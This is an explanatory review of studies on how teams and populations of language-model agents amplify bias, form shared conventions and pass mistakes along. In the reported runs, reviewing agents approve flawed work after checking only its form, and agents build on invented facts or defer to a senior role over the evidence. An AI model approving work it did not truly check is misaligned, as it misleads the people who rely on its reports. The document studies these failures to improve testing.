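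The gap between men and women also shrank in some cases. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the difference between the shares of men and women whom the agents correctly identified as high earners fell by a median of 80 per cent. Metrics could also move in opposite directions within one team. When GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini discussed incomes, the team's accuracy gap was smaller than any member's, but its precision gap was larger than any member's.

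Discussion may not have caused all of these changes. Models working alone were told not to give their reasoning, while team members were asked for a reason. Having to explain a verdict might change it even if nobody else reads the explanation. Testing single models that also had to give reasons would show how much the discussion contributed.

### Bias along a chain of agents

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, found that bias grew more consistently when agents passed their judgements down a line. Their benchmark, Discrim-Eval-Open, has 70 scenarios, including a kidney transplant, a work visa and a job offer. Each scenario presents three people who differ in age, gender and race but are otherwise nearly identical. Each agent divides a probability of 1 among the three according to who should have priority, and gives its reasons to the agents after it.

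The researchers treat any departure from an even split as bias and measure it with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. By their method, the coefficient for three people is two-thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities. An even split scores 0, a split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.267, and a split of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.4.

They built teams from eight models, and in most teams every agent ran on the same model. The table gives the last agent's average coefficient divided by the first agent's, for the models with the least and the most growth.

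| Team structure | Least growth | Most growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of four identical agents | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| Chain of doctor, engineer, lawyer and merchant | 0.89 | 1.75 |
| Chain of judge, analyst, reflector and summariser | 1.12 | 2.03 |
| Chain of judge, doctor, engineer and summariser | 1.40 | 2.09 |
| Six agents in parallel lines | 1.02 | 1.97 |
| Six agents, fully connected | 1.08 | 2.17 |
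| Seven agents, with a summariser in the middle and at the end | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Four fully connected groups in a row (four models only) | 1.65 | 2.56 |

Both figures below 1 are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose bias shrank along the two simplest chains. Li and colleagues write that bias accumulated in every configuration they tested, but these two results are exceptions. In the other structures, Gemini's bias grew as well.

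Growth slowed as the row got longer. In the row of four groups, GLM-4v's score rose from 0.14 to 0.27 after the first group, then to 0.31, 0.34 and 0.36. The first group multiplied the score by 1.9, and the last by about 1.05. The difference between the most and least favoured person still rose from 21 to 54 percentage points.

Li and colleagues attribute the growth to agents' readiness to agree with one another. An early agent makes a slightly uneven choice and gives a weak reason, which the next agent takes as evidence. Assigning one agent to question the others helped only briefly. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the coefficient fell from 0.147 to 0.091 when the reflector reviewed the analyst's work, then rose to 0.148 when the summariser wrote the final assessment.

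Bias also grew in teams that mixed models. A team of GPT-4o Mini agents doubled the first agent's bias, a team of DeepSeek-R1 agents increased it by 20 per cent, and a team of both increased it by 44 per cent.

Some of the bias that Li and colleagues attribute to teams was already visible in a single agent. They added the sentence "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society" to the visa scenario. In a published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had given the three applicants, aged 40, 60 and 90, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 without this sentence. With it, the first agent in the chain gave them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other three agents each gave 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The difference between the youngest and the oldest grew by 40 percentage points before any agent had read another's opinion, and by only 10 more in the rest of the chain. A test of one agent would have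 caught most of the effect if it had included the added sentence.

### Whether forced comparisons exaggerate the bias

The benchmark seems designed to bring out as much bias as possible. Its instructions tell agents to consider age, race and gender, which a lender's instructions would normally forbid. In the visa example, several of Gemini's answers gave this instruction as the reason for favouring the youngest applicant.

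The benchmark also turns yes-or-no questions into comparisons among three people. It adapts an earlier test by Anthropic, which asks about one person at a time, for example whether a patient should get a transplant. On that test, Li and colleagues found bias in only 9 to 11 per cent of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. They chose comparisons because most models answer yes for everyone, which leaves little bias to track. The comparison is realistic for a hospital with one kidney or an employer with one vacancy, but a lender with enough money can approve all three applicants. Agents in the benchmark could also decline to choose by giving each person a third.

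A more serious problem is that the Gini coefficient measures how decisive an answer is, whatever the reasons for it. In one kidney scenario the patients were 50, 80 and 90 years old, and the agents favoured the youngest because he would probably benefit for longest. The probability they assigned to him rose from 0.8 to 0.9 along the chain. By this measure, bias grew, though some doctors would defend the choice.

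Li and colleagues have some evidence that the choices followed a pattern. At the end of a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the favoured person was disproportionately often young, female or Black. That result covers only the last agent, so the first may have had the same preferences. A useful control would be three candidates who differ only in something irrelevant, such as a file number. If the probabilities the agents assigned to these candidates drifted just as far apart, the growing gap would come from a general tendency to agree and would be little evidence of prejudice.

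### Predicting a team's bias from its members

The two studies are easier to reconcile if agents tend to move towards what they have just read. Different models may be biased in opposite directions, so moving closer together would cancel part of their errors, while copies of one model are more likely to share a bias and reinforce it. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and mixing models can still amplify bias, as it did in the team that combined GPT-4o Mini with DeepSeek-R1.

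Madigan and colleagues conclude that a team's behaviour cannot be predicted from its members' behaviour, but their full results support a slightly weaker claim. Across 37 combinations of team, task and discussion format, the team's accuracy gap was smaller than every member's in 11 and larger than every member's in only three. A lender who assumed that a team would be no worse than its worst member would have been right in the other 34. For the precision gap, the same assumption would have failed in five.

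A team's accuracy gap can vary widely even when its worst member's gap is known. On the German credit data, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Nemo had accuracy gaps of 3.9, 7.5 and 1.4 points when working alone. The team's gap was 0.2 points after open discussion and 5.9 points when the models wrote drafts first.

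## Populations of language models that settle on a shared convention

The members of the credit teams already had some bias before they read one another's opinions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that a group of language models can reliably favour one of two options even when its members, tested alone, choose each about equally often. A later study by the same researchers and a colleague found that the number of agents affects how strong this collective bias is and sometimes which option it favours.

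### The naming game

Both studies use the *naming game*, a model of how a group comes to share a word when nobody is in charge. Baronchelli (2026) recounts its history in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. He and his colleagues studied it with very simple simulated agents in 2006. In 2015 he and Damon Centola tried it with people, who met in pairs and earned a reward if they gave the same name to a photograph of a face. When any two people in the group could be paired, one name spread until the whole group used it.

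In the version for language models, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. Each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they differ. The program then shows each agent the other's choice and picks another pair. An agent's instructions include its last five encounters and the goal of maximising its own points. The instructions describe a game with a single partner, so the agents have no indication that they belong to a group, and they earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees.

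The points favour neither word. Suppose the words are Q and M, and an agent expects its partner to say M with probability *p*. The average payoffs are:

- for saying M: 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50
- for saying Q: 100(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 100 − 150*p*

An agent does better on average by saying M when its partner is more likely to say M, and Q when its partner is more likely to say Q. The agent can only try to guess what its partner will say, so if groups keep settling on M, the cause must be how the agents respond to one another.

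### A bias that appears at the third encounter

Flint Ashery and colleagues mostly used groups of 24 agents, all running the same model. With ten letters to choose from, groups on three of the four models agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many encounters as there are agents. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups running Llama 3 settled on A. A test of one agent would have predicted this, because agents already strongly preferred A before their first encounter.

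Such a test gave no warning when the agents chose between Q and M. The last two columns of the table below give the number of *committed agents* needed to make a group abandon a letter it had already agreed on. Committed agents always say the other letter.

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs ending on M (of 40) | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
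|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50 per cent. The result for Claude is weak evidence of a collective bias, because a fair coin tossed 40 times would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. Chance cannot plausibly explain the results for the three Llama models.

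The researchers traced the source of the bias in Llama 3.1 by recording what an agent chose after each possible history. In its second encounter, an agent nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and nearly always switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch. It chose M 48.7 per cent of the time on average across the four equally likely histories, still not significantly different from half. By the third encounter, the average was 56.3 per cent.

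It rose because the agents treated mirror-image histories differently. When a Llama 3.1 agent had said M and heard Q, then switched to Q and heard M, it next chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. After the same history with the letters exchanged, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Each extra M makes other agents more likely to hear M, match on it and repeat it, so the group's preference for M grows. All 40 groups settled on M, although anyone who had stopped testing at the second encounter would have predicted Q.

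Llama 3 groups also developed collective biases between random six-character strings that single agents chose equally often, so the effect does not seem to depend much on the letters. It also appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions, where the preference for one of two random strings rose from 50.6 per cent at the first encounter to 63 per cent at the second.

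Committed agents can start a chain of changes, like the people in Granovetter's crowd who riot whatever the others do. The number needed to change a group's convention varied from one agent in 48 to two-thirds of the group, while experiments with people have found a threshold of about a quarter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Even when every agent started out remembering only matches on Q, the group soon switched to M.

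### From one agent's responses to groups of any size

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. (Flint was also first author of the earlier study, published under the name Flint Ashery.) Running a language model for every choice in a group of thousands would have cost too much, so they measured each model's behaviour once and used those measurements to simulate the groups.

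With two words, an encounter can end in four ways. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can therefore have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. For each of these, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. A simulated agent looks up the probabilities for its current memory and picks a word at random according to them.

The entry for an empty memory gives the agent's *default behaviour*, which is what it does when it has seen nothing from other agents. The complete list is its *response function*, which describes how its behaviour depends on what others have done.

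The preprint *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) checked this shortcut. For 64 memories, it compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 actual answers from Microsoft's Phi-4. Four comparisons showed a significant difference at the 5 per cent level, and about three would be expected to by chance. In three cases, it also ran live models in groups of various sizes, which settled on each word about as often as the simulated groups did.

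Flint and colleagues tested four models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a model from the Qwen family. They used eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". In groups of 24, the collective preference departed from the individual one in three ways:

- **Amplified.** Single Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that lean alone would suggest.
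- **Created.** Single agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversed.** Single agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

In the older theoretical version of the game, each agent has a fixed preference, and groups only amplify it. A group can create or reverse a preference only if its agents' preferences change with what they remember.

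Models with almost the same default behaviour could also produce opposite group preferences. When the options were "her" and "his", single agents behaved nearly alike across all four models, but groups running on Qwen and Phi-4 favoured "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. The table shows how often GPT-4o groups settled on "African" rather than "White". The last column gives the standard deviation of the share of agents who choose "African" first, assuming each first choice is a coin toss.

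| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" | Chance variation in first choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 28.9 points |
| 10 | 72.0% | 15.8 points |
| 100 | 98.1% | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.6 points |

Above a critical group size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. Two Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" were enough, while Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" could settle on either word until they had about 10,000 members. These sizes are estimates from a finite number of runs. Even if 1,000 runs all end on the same word, the other word could still have a chance of up to about 0.3 per cent in each run.

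### Why chance decides small groups but not large ones

In a group of three, a single chance match can put one word into most agents' memories before the difference in how the agents respond to the two words affects the outcome. In a group of 1,000, chance matches on the two words mostly cancel out, as the appraisers' independent errors did, leaving the small bias that all the agents share.

To work out what happens in a very large group, Flint and colleagues used a *mean-field* equation. This kind of equation ignores who happens to meet whom and follows only the share of agents with each memory:

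d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* will have memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Each agent has one encounter per unit of time on average. The first term on the right removes agents that had memory *k*, because every encounter updates their memories. The second term adds the agents that have memory *k* after an encounter. A random encounter pairs an agent with memory *i* and an agent with memory *j* with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and the double sum covers every combination.

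The response function gives the probabilities *P*ₖ. If agents with memories *i* and *j* choose the first word with probabilities *q*(*i*) and *q*(*j*), they match on it with probability *q*(*i*)*q*(*j*). The first agent then adds that match to its memory and drops its oldest encounter if it already has five. The other three outcomes work the same way.

A *fixed point* is a set of shares that no longer changes, so that arrivals and departures balance for every memory:

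*x*ₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Complete agreement on a word is a fixed point if agents that remember five matches on that word always say it again. Each word has one such point. A fixed point is stable if small departures from it die out, much as a brief slowdown dies out in a string-stable line of cars.

For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", agreement on either word is stable. According to figures in the preprint, each further encounter per agent eventually shrinks a small departure from agreement to about 40 per cent of its size if the agreed word is "African", and to about 54 per cent if it is "White". A group of any size that already agreed on "White" could therefore keep using it. Large groups still end on "African" because they start with empty memories, and the equation leads from that starting point to "African". The starting points that lead to a given fixed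 point form its *basin of attraction*.

A basin defined by the shares of 1,365 memories is hard to picture. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied a simpler game whose state is a single number. Each agent holds one of two opinions. The program repeatedly picks an agent, shows it everyone else's current opinion and asks it to choose again, without any memory of earlier rounds. If *m* is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the probability of choosing the first is closely approximated by:

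½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own bias.

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. When the group is evenly divided, an agent chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. A large group then has two stable states, one where about 99 per cent hold the first opinion and one where only 3 or 4 per cent do. The group moves to the higher state if initial support for the first opinion is above about 40 per cent, and to the lower state if it is below. For example, a group that starts at 45 per cent rises to about 99, and one that starts at 35 per cent falls to 3 or 4.

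If a coin toss decides each agent's starting opinion, support for the first opinion starts below 40 per cent in about 17 per cent of groups of ten, 2 per cent of groups of a hundred, and practically no groups of a thousand. Large groups therefore almost always start on the same side of the 40 per cent boundary and end in the same state. Chance can also move a small group across the boundary later.

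De Marzo and colleagues observed both outcomes in experiments. Groups of fifty agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first. When 90 per cent of the agents started with the second, virtually every group stayed with it. The researchers also added 35 agents that always supported the second opinion and removed them once the group had switched to it, and the group did not switch back. With renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents caused only a temporary change. The researchers calculated that for more than 60 per cent of about a hundred pairs of opinions, Gemma groups could get stuck on the one they would not otherwise choose.

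Some groups in the naming game never agree. When large groups of Llama models choose between "less" and "more", complete agreement on either word is unstable, so the group drifts away from it and keeps using a mixture of the two words.

### Group size as a test variable

Single Llama agents leaned towards the word "straight" over "gay", and the preference reversed only in groups of six or more. Testing only small groups would therefore give the wrong answer for large ones. Baronchelli, quoted by Quadir in a press release from City St George's, University of London, recommends testing a whole range of group sizes, because the behaviour can change qualitatively as groups grow.

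The press release's claim that "no amount of single-agent evaluation" will reveal such outcomes is too strong, because Flint and colleagues predicted the behaviour of whole groups from measurements of one model at a time. The traffic engineers similarly predicted how a line of cars would behave from tests on a single follower. A test of a model's default behaviour misses the preferences that interaction creates or reverses, but the model's full response function, combined with a simulation or the mean-field equation, can reveal them.

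Measuring the full response function is practical only in very small games. With ten words instead of two, each encounter could have a hundred outcomes, and an agent that remembers five encounters could have more than ten billion different memories. Agents that write to one another in ordinary sentences have far more possible histories than that, so a tester would have to sample likely histories or run the whole group.

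Larger groups do not always become more uniform. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an earlier study by De Marzo and co-workers in which each agent saw every other agent's choice between two meaningless options. Agreement became extremely unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, while groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. In the naming game, however, GPT-4o groups of 1,000 readily agreed on a word. Agreement therefore depends on both the size of the group and what each agent sees of it, and a tester would have to reproduce both.

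### Whether the models already know the game

Language models learn from text that includes decades of research on games like this one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents in the 2024 study may have been repeating what they had learned about how such games end. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory. Most recognised a coordination game and said the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many, though fewer, predicted that the players would settle on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the rules made agreement almost automatic, because after a match the program cut an agent's list of words to the one that had matched.

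In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered that the models had misidentified the game they were in. When asked, every model they tested assumed it had a single partner. Repeating the first successful word is a good strategy with one partner, but in a group it would leave different pairs using different words. They defended the rule about matches as a standard part of the game. They also pointed out that knowing how such games end would not explain why committed agents could overturn a settled word.

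Barrie and Törnberg's objection is stronger against the finding that groups agree than against the finding that they are biased. A model trained on text about coordination games would have learned that players tend to agree, but the theory gives no reason to prefer M to Q. The biases also appeared in the simulations by Flint and colleagues. The objection about shrinking lists does not apply to those simulations, because the agents only add the latest encounter to their memory and drop the oldest.

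Flint and colleagues think the individual preferences may reflect patterns in the training text, later training and the wording of the instructions, but they could not separate these causes. The cause matters less to someone testing a model than the fact that a preference can be absent from an agent's first choice and appear after a few encounters.

### How far the results carry over

In these experiments, "bias" means only a mismatch between what single agents choose and what the group settles on. Flint and colleagues do not say which word in a pair would be better. A group that settles on "her" in a word-matching game may not favour women when it screens job applicants. The same model might also respond differently if its instructions described a real task.

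Each group also consisted of copies of a single model. A mixed group might behave quite differently, because groups running different models favoured opposite words. The four models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones are now in use. The tested models also had to give their answer before their reasons, whereas many agents now reason before they act. When Flint and colleagues had agents exchange short justifications, collective biases still appeared and grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether preferences also reverse.

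Finally, any agent could meet any other. Most people and programs deal with a limited number of partners. In Centola and Baronchelli's experiment with people, different local names could persist when each person met only certain others. Researchers have begun to study language models under such restrictions. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) places agents on networks and gives them the response functions that Flint and colleagues measured. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) uses groups of 16 agents, each with three fixed partners.

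Agreement is much less complete outside the game. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026) tracks the names that 44,845 agents or accounts coined in about 2.6 million messages, in simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. In every setting, agents coined many names but few became shared, and agents near the coiner were the most likely to adopt one. In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different conventions.

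## Mistakes passed along in teams of AI agents doing a task

When a team of agents works on a task that has a right answer, the agents can spread a mistake by copying one another. The agents in the naming game lost nothing by copying because neither word was wrong.

Suppose three agents prepare a credit report on a company. The first reads the accounts and misreads a debt of 41 million euros as 4.1 million. The second divides this by the yearly revenue of 20.5 million and writes that the debt is a fifth of revenue, when it is twice revenue. The third reviews the report, confirms that no section is missing, that the division is right and that the accounts appear in the list of sources, and approves it. The second and third agents did their jobs correctly, but neither had instructions to open the accounts, where the mistake was easy to see.

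Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they traced 95 failed runs of agent teams back to where each first went wrong. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. The median run had five recorded steps between the original mistake and the first visible symptom. In one collection of runs, misread information travelled a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for invented facts, though only ten of those runs began with a misreading. In 90 per cent of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the record contained information that contradicted the mistake, but the agents did not use it.

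*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure. The later agents could in principle correct the errors that reached them, but they corrected only a small fraction.

### Reviews that check only the form

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven popular systems into 14 kinds. About 44 per cent of the failures came from the design of the system, for example when an agent ignored its instructions or repeated finished steps. Another 32 per cent arose between agents, for example when one drifted off the task or did not ask about an unclear request. The remaining 24 per cent occurred in checking the work.

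In one example, a team of agents wrote a chess program. The reviewing agent confirmed that the code compiled but did not test whether the program followed the rules of chess. When researchers added a check against the task's overall goal, the team's success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same 14 categories and found that wrongly approving a result was the failure that best separated failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones with the model Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94 and 50 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a team that hands in a wrong answer has usually approved it first. The people running the system may also miss the mistake, since *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without producing any error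 message.

### Independent workers, coordinators and peers

How far a mistake spreads should depend on who sees whose work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent workers.** Three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Coordinator.** One agent divides the work among three others, checks what they return and writes the answer.
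- **Peers.** Three agents discuss the task over three rounds until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid.** A coordinator directs the agents, which can also talk to one another.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. The table shows how each team's average success rate compared with the single agent's on five of the benchmarks. The changes are relative, so +80.8 per cent means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks.

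| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent workers | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, which consisted of command-line tasks, independent workers did 1.7 per cent better than a single agent, and teams with a coordinator did 19.2 per cent worse. The results for that benchmark and for software repair are less certain, because each model attempted only 20 tasks. Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

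Teams did well on financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. Making an item in Minecraft, however, takes a short sequence of steps, each of which depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the six blocks and crafting the wall. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents and used up much of its budget on messages. These losses came largely from splitting up a task that one agent could do easily, and may have had little to do with mistakes passing between agents.

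The study's best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45 per cent, adding more agents usually brought no gain.

### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent workers amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a coordinator by 4.4. The first figure cannot mean that independent workers fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks. A team that failed on every task would have only 1.87 times their failure rate.

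The study has two measures with similar names. *Task-level error amplification* is the ratio of failure rates:

(1 − *team's success rate*) / (1 − *single agent's success rate*)

*Trace-level error amplification* estimates how much extra computation coordination failures cause, based on the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in the records of each run. The method section defines it only in words. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level. The table gives both this measure and the task-level ratio, which is calculated from the study's average success rates.

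| | Single agent | Independent workers | Coordinator | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Task-level ratio | 1 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Trace-level factor | 1 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than most of these figures. By either calculation, independent workers fail somewhat more often than a single agent, and the other teams fail about as often as a single agent.

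The factor of 17.2 is also weak evidence that mistakes spread from agent to agent, because independent workers never see one another's work. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any check between a worker's mistake and the final output. When they used the trace-level factor and other measurements to predict success, the factor had no significant effect of its own. They concluded that efficiency and communication overhead better explained the differences between teams.

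A separate count of factual errors supports a more modest claim about checking. Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent workers made 4.6 per cent more. Coordinators were especially good at restoring information that an agent had left out. Omissions affected 8.3 per cent of the work in teams with a coordinator, compared with 24.1 per cent for independent workers. Coordinators reduced numerical errors less, from 23.2 per cent to 18.3 per cent, and in hybrid teams these errors rose to 26.4 per cent as rounding errors passed from agent to agent.

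### Correct minorities in medical teams

During discussion, agents can also drop a right answer that one of them already had. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined six systems in which language models play medical specialists and agree on an answer, in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They ran the systems on medical questions, some with images, and had another model check each of 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure.

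In 5.11 per cent of cases, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. In 28.76 per cent, the final answer gave too much weight to an agent's role, such as senior specialist, and too little to the evidence. In 98.42 per cent, agents repeated their first opinions during the discussion instead of looking at the evidence again.

Agents also made mistakes before any discussion began. In 16.63 per cent of cases, an agent stated something that the text or image did not support, and later agents often built on it. In one case, an agent chose the correct answer to a question about a tissue specimen but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and described the scene as an operation. In the discussion that followed, the agents elaborated on the imaginary operation.

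Deference to roles seemed to grow as the discussion went on. It appeared in 35.3 per cent of checks at the first attempt to combine the agents' opinions and in 68.75 per cent at the third. But the cases that reached a third attempt may be the ones the agents disagreed on most, so deference may not have increased within individual cases.

All these rates are approximate. Medical experts reviewed 200 findings where the checking model reported a failure and rejected 48. They also reviewed 200 where it reported no failure and rejected six. The audit counts faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right, so the rates do not measure how often discussion made a diagnosis worse. The teams had mixed results on accuracy compared with single models, and many did worse where the single model was already strong.

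*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes both problems in teams that estimated probabilities. In one case, agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence.

### A million steps without a mistake

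The strongest evidence that teams can control errors comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

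The researchers gave each agent a single move to make. It received the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and had to return the next move and the new position. Several agents answered independently, and the system kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins a vote with probability:

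*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If an agent is wrong once in a thousand moves, it would almost certainly fail in a task of a million moves when working alone. Requiring a lead of two votes on each move raises the chance of a perfect solution to about 35 per cent, and a lead of three, which MAKER used, raises it to 99.9 per cent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks would need few extra votes. MAKER achieved a perfect solution with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model.

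Dividing the task into single moves was essential. Two agents would seldom give exactly the same long series of moves, and the computation needed to reach a three-vote lead would rise exponentially with the length of the series.

The calculation also assumes that agents rarely make the same mistake on the same move. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two runs of the model had no errors in common. In the full puzzle, some moves were harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. A single bad move can ruin the result. If agents gave the same wrong answer to one move 60 per cent of the time, that answer would win the vote about 77 per cent of the time, and requiring a larger lead to win would make this more likely.

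To reduce shared mistakes, MAKER discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format. Confused agents tended to produce both kinds of answer. When the researchers instead repaired badly formatted answers and counted them as votes, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting because each agent had the strategy in its instructions, each move had one correct answer, and a program could check whether two answers matched. Agents writing a credit report would have to work out the steps themselves, and two good paragraphs about the same company might not match.

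### Newer models

Models that reason before answering seem less likely to let one mistake lead to another. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Sinha and co-workers in which models had to carry out a long plan. When models answered immediately, earlier mistakes in the record made later ones more likely. When Qwen3 reasoned first, its accuracy was still fairly stable at the hundredth turn.

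Newer models may also need less supervision in a team. Kim and colleagues tested three of them on web research. Independent workers running Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on 40 per cent of tasks, compared with 36 per cent for a single agent. Those running Gemini 3.0 Flash also did slightly better than a single agent, but those running GPT-5.2 did worse, at 35 per cent compared with 45 per cent for a single agent. A benchmark of 100 tasks is too small to confirm differences of a few points, but the results suggest that the poor performance of unchecked teams depends partly on the model.

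### When checking works

A checker can find a mistake only if it has information that reveals it. Li and colleagues state formally that if two runs leave identical records but one is right and the other wrong, no checker that reads only the record can judge both correctly, and adding more checkers of the same kind does not help. For example, an invented reference in a list of sources can look exactly like a real one until somebody searches for it.

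Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give a similar example from maintenance work. A program retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The procedure is genuine, so rereading it would not reveal the problem. The technician would have to compare it with a list of current procedures.

Checkers must also be able to catch mistakes that the original agent missed. Repeated checks have limited value when they all miss the same mistakes. Suppose a team makes 100 mistakes, and every checker misses the same 20 but catches nine in ten of the others. The first check catches 72 mistakes and leaves 28, the second leaves about 21, and the third leaves just over 20. If each check independently caught 72 per cent of the mistakes that reached it, only about two would remain after the third.

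Real blind spots can be much larger. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5 per cent of their own errors when they checked their work. The models could catch the same errors when they came from an outside source, so it may help to present work to a checker as someone else's. A model asked to reconsider may also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

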